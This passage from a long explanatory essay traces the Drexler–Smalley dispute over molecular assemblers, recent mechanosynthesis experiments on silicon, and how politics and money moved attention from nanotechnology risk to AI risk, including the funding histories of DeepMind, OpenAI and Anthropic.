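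Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. In what he called "machine-phase" chemistry, conveyors and positioning devices bring the reacting molecules together, instead of the solvents and random motion that do so in a flask. The atoms in each molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else has to hold them. Chemical groups fixed next to the reactive site can imitate the helpful effects of a solvent. Most unwanted reactions never happen because the molecules involved never meet. He expected a million operations a second, with the reliability of a computer's digital switches. An illustration with the letters showed one such operation, in which a tool pushes a carbon fragment into a strained double bond, twists by 90 degrees to break one of the bonds holding the fragment, then pulls away to break the other.

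Smalley was not persuaded. He agreed that pushing two molecules together with a robot arm would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Controlling the reaction would take many other atoms arranged around the site, much like an enzyme, and he argued that any such system would need a liquid. He had never seen a convincing argument that mechanical positioning would work reliably for more than "a very, very short list" of reactions.

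This was the most useful sentence in the exchange because an experiment could test it, but neither man had one to offer. Drexler pointed out that his calculations in *Nanosystems* had survived ten years of scrutiny, but unrefuted calculations can still leave out whatever makes a machine fail. Smalley had good reasons to expect most reactions to fail, but to show that an assembler was impossible, he needed the much stronger claim that no sufficient set of reactions would ever work. The question was still open when he died in 2005.

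Drexler had ended by asking for an independent scientific review, and in 2006 he got something close to one. A US National Research Council committee considered his proposals in *A Matter of Size*, its review of the federal nanotechnology programme. The committee accepted that theorists could calculate what such manufacturing systems might do. But it found that nobody could reliably predict the systems' range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency, or say which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding research that produced experimental demonstrations and linked them to the theory. People have quoted the report in support of both sides, but the committee endorsed neither.

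### Ten months on diamond

Freitas and Merkle were already trying to organise such experiments. In the early 2000s they had started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed to build a desktop-sized factory that would turn simple feedstocks such as natural gas or propane into diamond-like products. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then build complex structures under computer control, then run many tools in parallel, and finally combine these steps in a factory. They hoped to finish everything but the factory by 2023 and to have factories on sale by 2030.

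Almost everyone involved was a theorist. One of their papers, which titotal works through in detail, simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was a small diamond-like cage with two germanium atoms holding the pair. Pressing the pair onto the surface released about 3 electronvolts, and pulling the tool away took about 5. A machine can supply that energy by pulling, but the carbon may come away with the tool, and this outcome had a lower energy than leaving the carbon on the surface. In the simulated trials, the germanium tool failed to leave the carbon behind in four cases out of five, and a silicon version failed every time.

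Drexler's own allies found the sticky fingers problem in their calculations. A later paper used a more advanced simulation, in which the germanium tool released the pair of atoms every time. The result seemed odd to titotal, but he could not rule it out. The theorists had also found that two tools would fuse if their tips touched, and that a tool could spoil itself by pulling hydrogen off another, which would make it hard to run many of them side by side.

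Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the collaboration's only experimental team. In a 2004 debate he had called even the most basic reaction in the plan "practically near-impossible", partly because he couldn't see how an experimenter would find one tool with another. He also knew from his own work that molecules meant to slide across a surface often stuck permanently to the probe. But he thought the idea deserved a test, and in 2008 he began a project to do mechanosynthesis on diamond.

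He told titotal that his group spent ten months on it and got "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images. They were using an atomic force microscope, which senses the force between a fine tip and the surface beneath it. This was the right instrument for a project that aimed to cause reactions by force, but an experimenter who can't see a surface's individual atoms can't tell whether a pair of carbon atoms has landed on it. Nobody had yet published an atomic force image that showed the individual atoms of diamond. Another group did so in 2010.

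Diamond made it harder to repair the tip and to prepare the surface. The tip is only useful while its last few atoms are in good order. On silicon, an experimenter can usually restore a damaged tip with a pulse of voltage or by pushing it gently into the surface, so that it picks up a fresh end of silicon atoms. Diamond is too hard for this, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there, and then find the original place on the diamond again. To get clean, flat silicon, a laboratory passes a current through the sample until it reaches about 1,200°C and then lets it cool, but a good diamond surface takes much more work.

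After about a year Moriarty's group switched to silicon, where they had much more success. They got as far as making a tiny mechanical switch that a microscope tip could flip by force. They never tested the collaboration's tool on diamond, so their failure there is very weak evidence about whether Smalley was right. Problems with the microscopy stopped them before they reached the chemistry. Years of simulation had not revealed this kind of obstacle, and only one team had looked for it.

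In September 2023 titotal called the diamond work "fairly dead" and found hardly any mention of it in the literature after 2013. Depositing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard. titotal guessed that molecular nanotechnology would take at least sixty years at the current rate of research, if it happened at all. Moriarty added that nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure in the 33 years since IBM researchers first arranged single atoms into letters.

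This was a fair summary of the experiments published by 2023. But Freitas and Merkle were still pursuing the work with CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, and were among the inventors on a mechanosynthesis patent that came out that year. The company's first papers on its experiments appeared in 2025.

### A microscope turned upside down

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal needle less than a nanometre above a surface and applies a voltage, which drives a small current across the gap. The current falls so steeply with distance that the instrument can trace the outline of single atoms. The needle can also push atoms around or knock them off the surface. But experimenters rarely know exactly which atoms are at the needle's tip, and these can change during use, so the same operation may give a different result the next time.

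In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) swapped the positions of the probe and the sample. Where the moving needle would normally be, they mounted a silicon chip with a pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre tall, and heated it until the peak became a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across. They scattered tall, stiff, identical molecules on the silicon surface facing the chip. When the chip passes a molecule, that molecule acts as the needle and produces an image of the chip. The molecules also serve as tools for building on the chip.

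The tool has a rigid cage, mostly of carbon, with a germanium atom at the top. Three legs bond the cage to the silicon below, and a pair of carbon atoms sticks up from the germanium. An iodine atom caps the pair so that it doesn't react too early. The whole experiment takes place in a vacuum at about 4 degrees above absolute zero:

1. The operators look for a molecule that stands upright and use it to image the chip.
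2. They raise the voltage until the iodine comes off, which leaves the end carbon very reactive.
3. They line the molecule up with the chosen atom and set the voltage to zero. Then they move the chip closer, going 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) deeper each time, until something reacts.
4. They pull the chip back, look at the spot again, and check it with a fresh molecule.

The group first used this to remove single hydrogen atoms from a layer covering the chip, which was mechanosynthesis as Drexler had described it. When the two sides are far apart, a hydrogen atom must cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts to move from the silicon to the carbon, and it has almost no chance of doing so at such a low temperature. Bringing the two sides together shrinks the barrier until it disappears, and the hydrogen then moves to the carbon, where its energy is about 2 electronvolts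 lower. The operation worked in 27 of 28 trials.

### Adding carbon and removing silicon

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) deposited a pair of carbon atoms on a silicon chip, which is harder than removing atoms. They used voltage pulses to knock two neighbouring hydrogen atoms off the chip, exposing two reactive silicon atoms on either side of a shallow trough. Then they brought up the tool with the voltage at zero, and the carbon at its end bonded to one of the silicon atoms. When they pulled the tool away, the bond between carbon and germanium broke. According to their simulations, the loose end of the carbon pair then dropped across the trough and bonded to the other silicon atom.

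The pair landed as intended in 184 of 197 attempts. The group repeated the operation with fresh tools to lay out nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X. They also pressed a second pair onto one already in place, forming a chain of four carbon atoms, and then made two such chains side by side. The structures stayed intact for as long as the group watched them, which was days for the chains and up to weeks for the pairs.

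The images do not identify atoms directly, so the group had to infer what they had made by comparing the images with simulations. Some independent support came from work that became *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026). In that work, researchers at the company made the same carbon pair on bare silicon by stripping hydrogen from adsorbed gas molecules, though they did not control where the pair formed.

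The tool was much less reliable on bare silicon. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) pressed the same tool onto a chip without the hydrogen layer, and it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, the carbon stayed on the tool and pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. Because the results were so uncertain, the group could rarely aim for a particular arrangement that took more than about five operations.

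They then redesigned the tool so that it only removed silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which grips the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule had fewer ways to attach itself to the surface. The new tool pulled out a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and all 100 at 77 degrees above, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The group used it to cut an L-shaped pit by removing about ten atoms one by one. Once, a stray silicon atom ended up on the surface, and they removed it.

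| Operation | Surface | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside the first | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
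| Extend the other pair to four carbons | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | Bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

All of this comes from one company, which wants to commercialise the technology, holds patents on it and keeps the underlying data private. Confidence would increase considerably if another laboratory repeated even the simplest operation.

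### What is left of Smalley's objections

These experiments count against the fat fingers objection. One tool was enough for each operation because the crystal held the neighbouring atoms in place, much as Drexler and his colleagues had said in 2001. The experiments also count against Smalley's claim that any such system would need a liquid, since the reactions happened in a vacuum on a cold, dry surface.

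Sticky fingers were a real problem on bare silicon, where the tool failed to release its carbon about half the time. Preparing the site with hydrogen raised the success rate to 93%, and when the chemists wanted to remove silicon, they made use of the stickiness. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from the cryonics publication Biostasis, concludes that in these limited systems both problems were matters of design, not fundamental prohibitions. Biostasis has an interest in the answer, because many people who arrange to be frozen hope that molecular machines will one day repair them, but the numbers support its conclusion.

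Smalley's "very, very short list" has held up better. The company has shown four kinds of operation, all on silicon and involving three elements: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing a pair of carbon atoms and extending that pair. Designers also cannot simply calculate what will work. By the group's estimates, the carbon's bond to the tool is slightly stronger than its bond to the chip, so a chemist going by those figures alone might have expected the carbon to come away with the tool, but it usually stayed on the chip. The chemistry is as subtle as Smalley said, though experimenters seem able to work with it.

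### How far this is from a self-copying machine

Errors add up quickly. If the four steps that make the pair of four-carbon chains succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing them all without a mistake is

$$0.93 \times 0.97 \times 0.92 \times 0.84 \approx 0.70$$

for a pattern of eight carbon atoms. At 93% per step, a run of a hundred placements would come out perfect roughly once in a thousand tries. Drexler allowed a billion atoms for his replicator. To have an even chance of placing a billion atoms one at a time without an error, a machine would have to fail less than once in a billion operations. Real machines tolerate some faults, and an operator who can see a mistake can sometimes undo it, as the group did with the stray silicon atom. But every repair is another operation that can fail.

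The tools are also far from anything that could copy itself, so an accident with them could ruin a sample but not start gray goo. Each molecule places one carbon pair and is then spent, so the operators have to find another. Chemists make the molecules in ordinary glassware, and people etch the chips, run the vacuum pumps and supply the liquid helium. A self-copying machine would have to make its own tools, building site and whatever moves them, all from raw materials. Nothing the company has built so far has a moving part, and its results are on silicon, not the diamond that Drexler's designs relied on.

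Speed is another gap, which AI has begun to help narrow. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, researchers gave control of a scanning tunnelling microscope to a system that uses one model to locate molecules on a copper surface and another, trained by reward, to select how to move them. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), the system arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb pattern in 25 hours, using about 900 moves. Electrons in the finished pattern showed a characteristic signature of graphene, confirming that the arrangement had worked. A person still had to repair the tip occasionally, a task that had taken up so much of Moriarty's time.

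This system moves whole molecules across a surface but doesn't build upwards by forming new bonds, so it isn't a route to an assembler on its own, though it could take over much of the tedious work on other routes. Each move took roughly a minute, so a billion placements would take about 1,900 years, compared with the seventeen minutes in Drexler's example. Closing that gap would require enormous numbers of tools working at once, and no one has yet run even two mechanosynthetic tools in parallel on a shared product.

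### The protein route

Drexler's first proposal, in 1981, was to start with proteins, and molecular engineering has advanced furthest there. A protein is a chain that folds into a shape, and for decades nobody could reliably predict the shape from the chain, let alone design a chain that would fold into a chosen shape. AI has largely changed that. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker, for designing new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, for predicting the structures of existing ones. In 2022 Baker's group reported protein rings and axles that fit together like machine parts, although they had no motor to drive the rotation.

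Proteins have one great advantage over tools on a silicon surface because living cells can make them. A designer can order a strand of DNA, put it into bacteria and get back trillions of copies of the protein. Other researchers build with DNA itself, folding it into boxes and other shapes, and one team has used a DNA device against tumours in mice. A British group has made a molecular arm, driven by changes in the acidity of the surrounding liquid, that picks up a molecule, swings it to another place and puts it down.

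But all of this happens in water, so Smalley's question about what such machines can build still applies. Drexler's plan relied on protein machines to build sturdier successors that could work without water, and nobody has yet taken that first step. titotal doubted that the step would even help, since a wobbly biological arm seems a worse mount for a reactive tool than a computer-controlled microscope. Protein design may well produce dangerous things, but they would probably be more like engineered organisms, which Bostrom listed separately, than like the dry, hard replicators of *Engines*.

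### Impossible, hard, underfunded or late

People who say that nanotechnology failed may mean that assemblers are impossible, that they are very hard to build, that nobody paid for the work, or that they are behind schedule. How much anyone should worry depends on which of these claims is true, and the evidence for each is different.

The impossibility argument is now the weakest of them, at least in the form that Smalley defended. Mechanical positioning can reliably make and break chosen bonds in a vacuum. Informed people disagree widely on the separate question of whether anyone could build a complete, self-copying factory out of diamond-like material. In their 2023 exchange, titotal put the chance that such a factory is possible even in principle at no more than 10%, while Kokotajlo put it at about 80%. Titotal's doubts were mostly about the material, since both put the chance at around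 95% that some kind of self-copying machine, made of any material, could outdo present-day life, though titotal had no idea by how much.

A lot of evidence shows that the work is hard. A capable group spent ten months trying and failing to see a diamond surface properly. Eighteen years after that project began, the best results in the field involve a few dozen atoms of an easier material in a helium-cooled vacuum chamber. Difficulties also kept appearing where the theorists had not looked.

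Lack of money probably explains part of the delay. The Nanofactory Collaboration had less funding than it wanted and only one experimental team, though more funding in 2008 would not have made diamond easier to image that year. CBN Nano Technologies had support from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company, and its paper on placing carbon has 47 authors. But the company also changed the material, the tools and the microscope, so nobody can say how much of its success was due to the money.

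The claim that nanotechnology is merely late would matter most for the old fears, because it implies that the arms race Drexler described is still coming. The collaboration's timetable had programmable assembly and parallel production finished by 2023. By December 2026, its founders and their colleagues had achieved something like the first stage, on silicon, and a very small beginning of the second. A delayed project could produce these results, but so could a technique that never gets past a few hundred atoms, and about a year of papers is too little to tell the two apart. Longer error-free sequences, reusable tools and a first structure with a moving part would make it more plausible that the technology is only late.

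"Hard" is therefore the best-supported of the four, and underfunding probably contributed. This justifies the people who stopped expecting assemblers soon, and so far they have been right. Anyone who stopped worrying because they thought Smalley had proved assemblers impossible was relying on an argument that later laboratory results have weakened.

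## The view that politics and money decided it

Chemists could have won the argument about assemblers even if they were wrong, because a lot of money depended on it. The US government spent $115 million on nanotechnology in 1997. By 2004 it was spending almost $1 billion a year, hardly any of it on machines that build with single molecules. On this view, researchers and companies that wanted the money had to distance themselves from the idea of gray goo, so they pushed out the man who had described it, and fear of nanotechnology stopped being respectable. Meanwhile, a few rich donors began paying people to work on the dangers of AI. In this account, new evidence about either technology had little to do with the change in fears.

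### How "nanotechnology" came to mean materials science

Drexler used "nanotechnology" to mean assemblers, and he made the word famous with *Engines*. Others used it more broadly from early on. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had coined it in 1974 for very precise machining, and in October 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered funding for making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres across. A definition based on size includes fine powders, thin coatings and computer chips, whether or not anybody places a molecule on purpose.

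*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) traces how the size definition won in the United States. It draws on interviews with 16 people, 52 issues of the Foresight Institute's newsletter, 262 items from the journal *Science*, the transcripts of 12 congressional hearings and 327 news stories. For most of the 1990s the press wrote mainly about Drexler's version, often in reviews of science-fiction novels, and most scientists who had heard of it thought it had no scientific basis. But the word "nanotechnology" excited people, and by the mid-1990s chemists and physicists were applying it to their own work. Smalley repeated the futurists' promises of a new era but rejected their self-copying machines. One physicist said in an interview for the study that researchers seeking government money had engaged in hype "way beyond Drexler".

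The money came through the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal programme that Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, had been planning since 1997. The historian Patrick McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, describes how Roco won over two of President Clinton's advisers when he presented the proposal at a two-hour White House meeting in March 1999. Clinton announced the programme at Caltech in January 2000 and mentioned the physicist Richard Feynman, who had given a talk there in 1959 about arranging atoms one by one. Drexler had long claimed Feynman as a forerunner. That autumn Congress approved about $465 million, 72% more than the year before.

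Roco's allies had many arguments for the initiative that did not involve assemblers. Japan had pledged $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991, and American politicians were afraid of losing another industry. Medical research budgets were growing fast while those for physics, chemistry and engineering stood still, and a lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that the initiative was a way to correct this. It would also spread grants over many universities, which appealed to senators from states that usually got little research money. *The Discursive and Operational Foundations of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Gallo, 2009) finds that the initiative followed the National Science Foundation's old habit of promising social benefits from basic science and building support by paying for facilities. Most of the money in a programme designed this way would probably have gone to materials science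 even if nobody had disliked Drexler.

Still, Drexler's ideas helped win support for nanotechnology. In *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007), the sociologist Cynthia Selin argues that speculative claims gave the field its legitimacy, and that people later applied the term to nearer-term work so that the field could start to deliver results. A 2004 article in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, complained that politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision but got stain-resistant trousers. It quoted Michael Burgess, a Republican congressman, who had told the House in November 2003 that the country was moving from miniaturisation to "an age of self-replication".

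### A study that Congress decided not to order

Burgess was speaking about the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised another $3.7 billion over four years. An early version of the bill called for a "study on molecular manufacturing". Keiper (2005), reporting for a nanotechnology blog, noted that the study was meant to reach as much consensus as possible. It would have assessed the technical merits of Drexler's proposal and, if possible, produced a timeline and a research agenda.

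Under the final text, available from GovInfo, the National Research Council was to assess only whether "molecular self-assembly" is feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules form a structure without anything placing them, as soap molecules do in a bubble. Chemists had been doing this for years, so there was little reason to ask whether it was feasible.

There is good evidence that the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry lobby, wanted the change. Its executive vice president, Nathan Tinker, described the lobbying on the record in Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004). Alliance leaders had told Senator John McCain's staff that the study was a problem and that the government should concentrate on technologies that would have a market within about 15 years. Tinker put the cost of the study at around $5 million and asked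 what anybody would learn from it. The $5 million was about 0.14% of what the Act authorised, so saving money can't have been much of a motive.

The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, gave another explanation, saying that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reprints the remark. Modzelewski also wrote an article mocking the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed the study, although a colleague had already admitted asking for its removal.

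The public debate between Drexler and Smalley came too late to affect any of this. According to the dates in the NIH's legislative summary, *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, both houses had passed the bill by 20 November. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed their letters on 1 December, and President Bush signed the bill two days later.

But the lobbyists won less than people often suppose. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) split its assignment into two parts and examined Drexler's proposals anyway. In 2003, Drexler's supporters lost an official timeline and research agenda, which might have helped people looking for grants a good deal.

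### Why Drexler became an embarrassment

Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee about clean manufacturing in 1992, and its chairman, Al Gore, was enthusiastic. Merkle testified in 1999, and Kurzweil and Christine Peterson in 2003. No futurist appeared after that in the hearings that Granqvist and Laurila studied. In an October 2004 profile for *Wired*, the journalist Ed Regis described Drexler as a man on the margins of the field he had helped to establish.

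Scientists with grants had reason to avoid Drexler, because the public could turn against nanotechnology if people associated it with the end of the world, as European consumers had recently turned against genetically modified food. At a Senate hearing in May 2000, a month after Joy's essay, the chairman mentioned the "hysteria and fear" over modified crops. In 2003 the chemist Vicki Colvin warned Congress about a "wow-to-yuck" reversal. In his last letter to Drexler, Smalley made a complaint about public relations rather than chemistry, that Drexler and his followers had "scared our children".

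Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, argued that a coalition of researchers had stretched the word to cover almost anything small, so that unrelated work could share in Feynman's prestige. He said its leaders then worried that public fear would interfere with their funding, and tried to narrow the word so that it excluded only the machines Feynman had imagined. Drexler was not a neutral witness, but scholars with no stake in assemblers agree with part of his account. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, a study of the Drexler–Smalley debate, write that deciding whose research counts as nanotechnology and who may speak for it is "a highly political process."

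The evidence that fear of losing money produced the scientific objections is weaker. McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's essay influenced Congress in 2000, and nanotechnology funding grew every year while gray goo was in the newspapers. Smalley was already making his "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections in 1997, before the government formed the working group that planned the initiative. He ran a nanotechnology centre by then, so he had a stake in the field, but he could have kept quiet about assemblers, as most of his colleagues did. Most likely, he sincerely thought assemblers were impossible, and the money made him much more eager to say so publicly.

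### Giving up gray goo

In 2004 Drexler himself tried to dispel the fear of gray goo. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which he published that year with Chris Phoenix, argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't require free-roaming replicators. A desktop factory can make the parts for another one while staying in place. It is simpler and more efficient than a swarm, because a machine that operates in the wild also has to carry its own chemical plant, fuel system and controls. Manufacturers would therefore have no reason to do the difficult extra engineering.

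The press garbled the message. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, Drexler (2004) complained that a Sydney newspaper had reported him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, as warning of powerful new weapons. He called gray goo an "obsolete distraction". He still thought he had been right to describe the dangers in 1986, but he wished he had chosen a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", and had introduced the picture of a desktop machine on small rubber feet sooner.

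The timing suggests that this was partly a scientific correction and partly a political retreat. Drexler pointed out that designers had begun to drop small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier, and in a later comment in a scientific journal he dated the change to *Nanosystems* in 1992. So he hadn't invented the new design to placate funders. But he let the old image circulate for years and campaigned against it only after it had damaged him.

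The paper's argument is also narrower than its publicity, because it covers only the incentives of manufacturers, who would have no reason to build a runaway replicator. Someone who wanted to destroy things could still do the extra engineering, and Drexler conceded that no physical law forbids such a machine. Drexler and Phoenix had dealt with the accident that Bostrom ranked sixth in 2002, but not with the deliberate misuse that he ranked first. Drexler said the chief danger was what people would choose to do with such machines in a world of economic and military competition, but that worry had no catchy name, and few people outside his circle took it up.

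A report that July from Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering pushed attention the same way. The British government had asked for it in 2003, after Prince Charles expressed concern about nanotechnology. The two academies dealt with gray goo in an annex, where they found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They thought regulators should worry more about the possible toxicity of manufactured nanoparticles, some of which were already in sunscreens and cosmetics. They recommended treating a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance and keeping manufactured nanoparticles out of the environment as far as possible until more was known.

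This was sensible for a regulator, because companies were selling particles and nobody was selling assemblers. It also gave the officials and academics who worked on nanotechnology's risks something they could measure. Andrew Maynard co-chaired a US government group on health and environmental effects. He and a co-author recall in The Conversation that by then the work was about toxicity, ethics, regulation and public trust. The 2003 Act also funded studies of such questions. A young researcher who wanted to study the dangers of nanotechnology could therefore find a job, provided they were not the dangers Drexler had described. But "no evidence for the foreseeable future" is a statement about timing, and the report contained little technical argument about what might come later.

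### Did established scientists capture the money?

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who had moderated the main online forum on nanotechnology for ten years, makes the harshest accusation. In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), he argues that the initiative set off a fight in which established scientists took over the name, discredited the people who had been working on real nanotechnology, and kept the funding. He thinks public research money tends to let well-connected groups take control of a field and shut out newcomers. As evidence, he cites an OECD analysis that linked private research spending to faster economic growth and government research spending to slower growth.

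That analysis has almost no bearing on nanotechnology. Governments differ in many ways besides their research budgets, and we can't tell from a pattern across whole economies whether chemists cheated Drexler in 2003. The record of the lobbying is much better evidence for Hall, but his account has other problems. The size definition was in use 13 years before there was a large prize to fight over. Roco's plan covered nanoscale science in general from the beginning, so nobody diverted an existing budget for assemblers. Drexler's allies were mostly theorists, so there were very few experimenters to shut out.

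For Hall's thesis to hold, the same thing must also have happened everywhere. American lobbyists had no say over research budgets in Japan, Germany or China, and nobody built an assembler there either. In 2008, a British government research council gave Moriarty about $3 million for his diamond experiments, the test that Drexler's side most wanted. The same year, the US military's research agency, DARPA, began supporting work at Zyvex on building with atomic precision on silicon. These grants are hard to reconcile with the view that a hostile establishment starved the field completely.

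More money would probably still have made some difference. A well-funded group might have matched CBN Nano Technologies' results five or ten years earlier. Those results are far from an assembler, but getting them sooner could have affected how much people feared nanotechnology. If researchers had been reliably placing carbon on silicon in 2012, Bostrom and the people around him would have had an advancing technology to follow, with new results every year. The most defensible version of the political view seems to be that lobbying may have delayed the small successes that would have kept people's attention, though it didn't prevent assemblers.

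Even this version doesn't quite fit how the people who feared nanotechnology behaved. They were Drexler's friends and readers, who knew about the fight over the Act and mostly took his side, so a trade association's snub was unlikely to change their minds. At the Oxford conference in 2008, almost five years after Bush signed the Act, participants still rated nanotechnology weapons as great a risk as AI. Politics quickly removed assemblers from government reports, but transhumanists' worry took much longer to fade.

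### What happened to the nanotechnology organisations

The Foresight Institute increased its commitment to nanotechnology before moving away from it. In May 2005 it renamed itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute, with a mission of ensuring that nanotechnology was beneficial. Granqvist and Laurila read this as an adjustment to defeat, because the institute now talked about benefits to a wide range of interested parties and played down self-replicating machines.

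Hall became president of the Foresight Institute in February 2009, and the institute went back to its old name that year. He had published a book on machine ethics, *Beyond AI*, two years before, and he widened the institute's work to include AI and restored an earlier motto, "Preparing for future technologies". *Prometheus*, a post from that time, was his answer to Phoenix, who had wondered whether the institute would now pay more attention to the dangers of molecular manufacturing. Hall replied that by far the greatest danger he saw was that it would come too late, or that the wrong people would develop it. He compared the critics to early humans setting up panels to study fire. So the oldest organisation in the field had a president who was less afraid of nanotechnology than its founder had been, more because of his optimism than because of any grant.

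Phoenix's organisation, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, was the most committed to the old fears. It depended heavily on Phoenix and Mike Treder, and Treder moved on to help run the IEET. The center published little after about 2010. No big donor stepped in, no university took over its work, and later arrivals who wanted to study nanowar had nowhere obvious to apply.

In mid-2025 the Foresight Institute was giving out $5 million a year in grants to make advanced AI go well. For molecular nanotechnology, it offered quick grants of around $10,000 and annual Feynman Prizes of $5,000 each for theory and experiment. The institute still supports nanotechnology, but to help build it rather than to guard against it.

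### Who paid for the fear of AI

Work on AI risk started with much less money. Two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, funded the start of the Singularity Institute in 2000, and for most of its first decade it operated on well under $1 million a year. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became its most important donor in the mid-2000s and eventually gave it more than $1 million. He also backed the Singularity Summit, a conference that the institute first held at Stanford in May 2006. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Drexler and Peterson all spoke there.

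The summits brought donors together with people who wanted to build AI. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting DeepMind. Legg already believed that advanced AI might destroy humanity. Thiel's investment firm became one of DeepMind's first backers. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, also invested. He had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays. He later funded the Singularity Institute and co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk, one at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

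OpenAI's origins are similar. Elon Musk, who had also invested in DeepMind, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his followers in August 2014 and gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million a few months later. In December 2015 he and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, with $1 billion in pledges from a group that again included Thiel. They presented it as a safer alternative to leaving the technology to one large company. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had helped DeepMind get funded.

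Donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give, arrived later with much more money. Open Philanthropy, the foundation financed mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, looked briefly into atomically precise manufacturing and made AI risk a priority in the mid-2010s. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years and got a seat on the board. A group of OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic, and in 2021 Tallinn led the company's first funding round, in which Moskovitz also invested.

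The links between the old mailing list and the AI laboratories are therefore well documented, but they don't show that money created the fear. Each donor was persuaded before giving, and by then Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been writing about dangerous AI for years. The donations did create jobs, fellowships and conferences, which brought in people who might otherwise have worked on something else. They also helped to start companies whose products later drew wide public attention to AI. Nanotechnology had rich supporters too. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor helped to fund two offshoots of the Foresight Institute in 1991, and Zyvex's founder put his own fortune into the company. Neither contribution led to anything the public could try.

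Private money also left people freer to tell frightening stories. Such stories were a liability for Roco's allies, who had to reassure a congressional committee every year, but Thiel and Tallinn didn't have to reassure anybody. Some founders saw the danger of AI as a reason to start a company, because they thought it would be better if careful people built the technology first. Critics of the AI companies suspect that talk of extinction is also good advertising, because it makes the product sound powerful. Advertising may explain why a company with customers talks this way, but it can't explain why people did so in 2000, when they had nothing to sell.

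### Which subject was respectable?

If these groups had wanted approval, they would have picked nanotechnology. In 2000 it had the President's support and a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars. AI had disappointed its funders twice in thirty years, and most researchers in the field avoided talking about human-level machines because it made them sound like cranks. Altman wrote in the same 2023 message that when DeepMind was looking for investors, the subject was "extremely outside the overton window", meaning the range of ideas that people can discuss without losing credibility.

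Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, chaired Drexler's doctoral committee. The two discussed AI safety in about 1990, but Drexler took more than 25 years to write up his ideas. In a 2018 talk to effective altruists in London, he said that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and that this had reversed: "You can talk about advanced AI, but not about advanced nanotechnology." By then he was working down the hall from Bostrom and had given versions of the talk at OpenAI and DeepMind.

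People sometimes quote this remark in support of the political view, but it supports only half of it. It is good evidence that social pressure limits what experts will discuss, and it comes from someone whom that pressure hurt. It also means that Yudkowsky, den Otter and the Singularity Institute's first donors took up AI while it was the less acceptable of the two subjects. Respectability and money can't have drawn them to it, because it offered neither. (Drexler was also speaking loosely about the earlier period. Most chemists had never been willing to talk about his kind of nanotechnology.)

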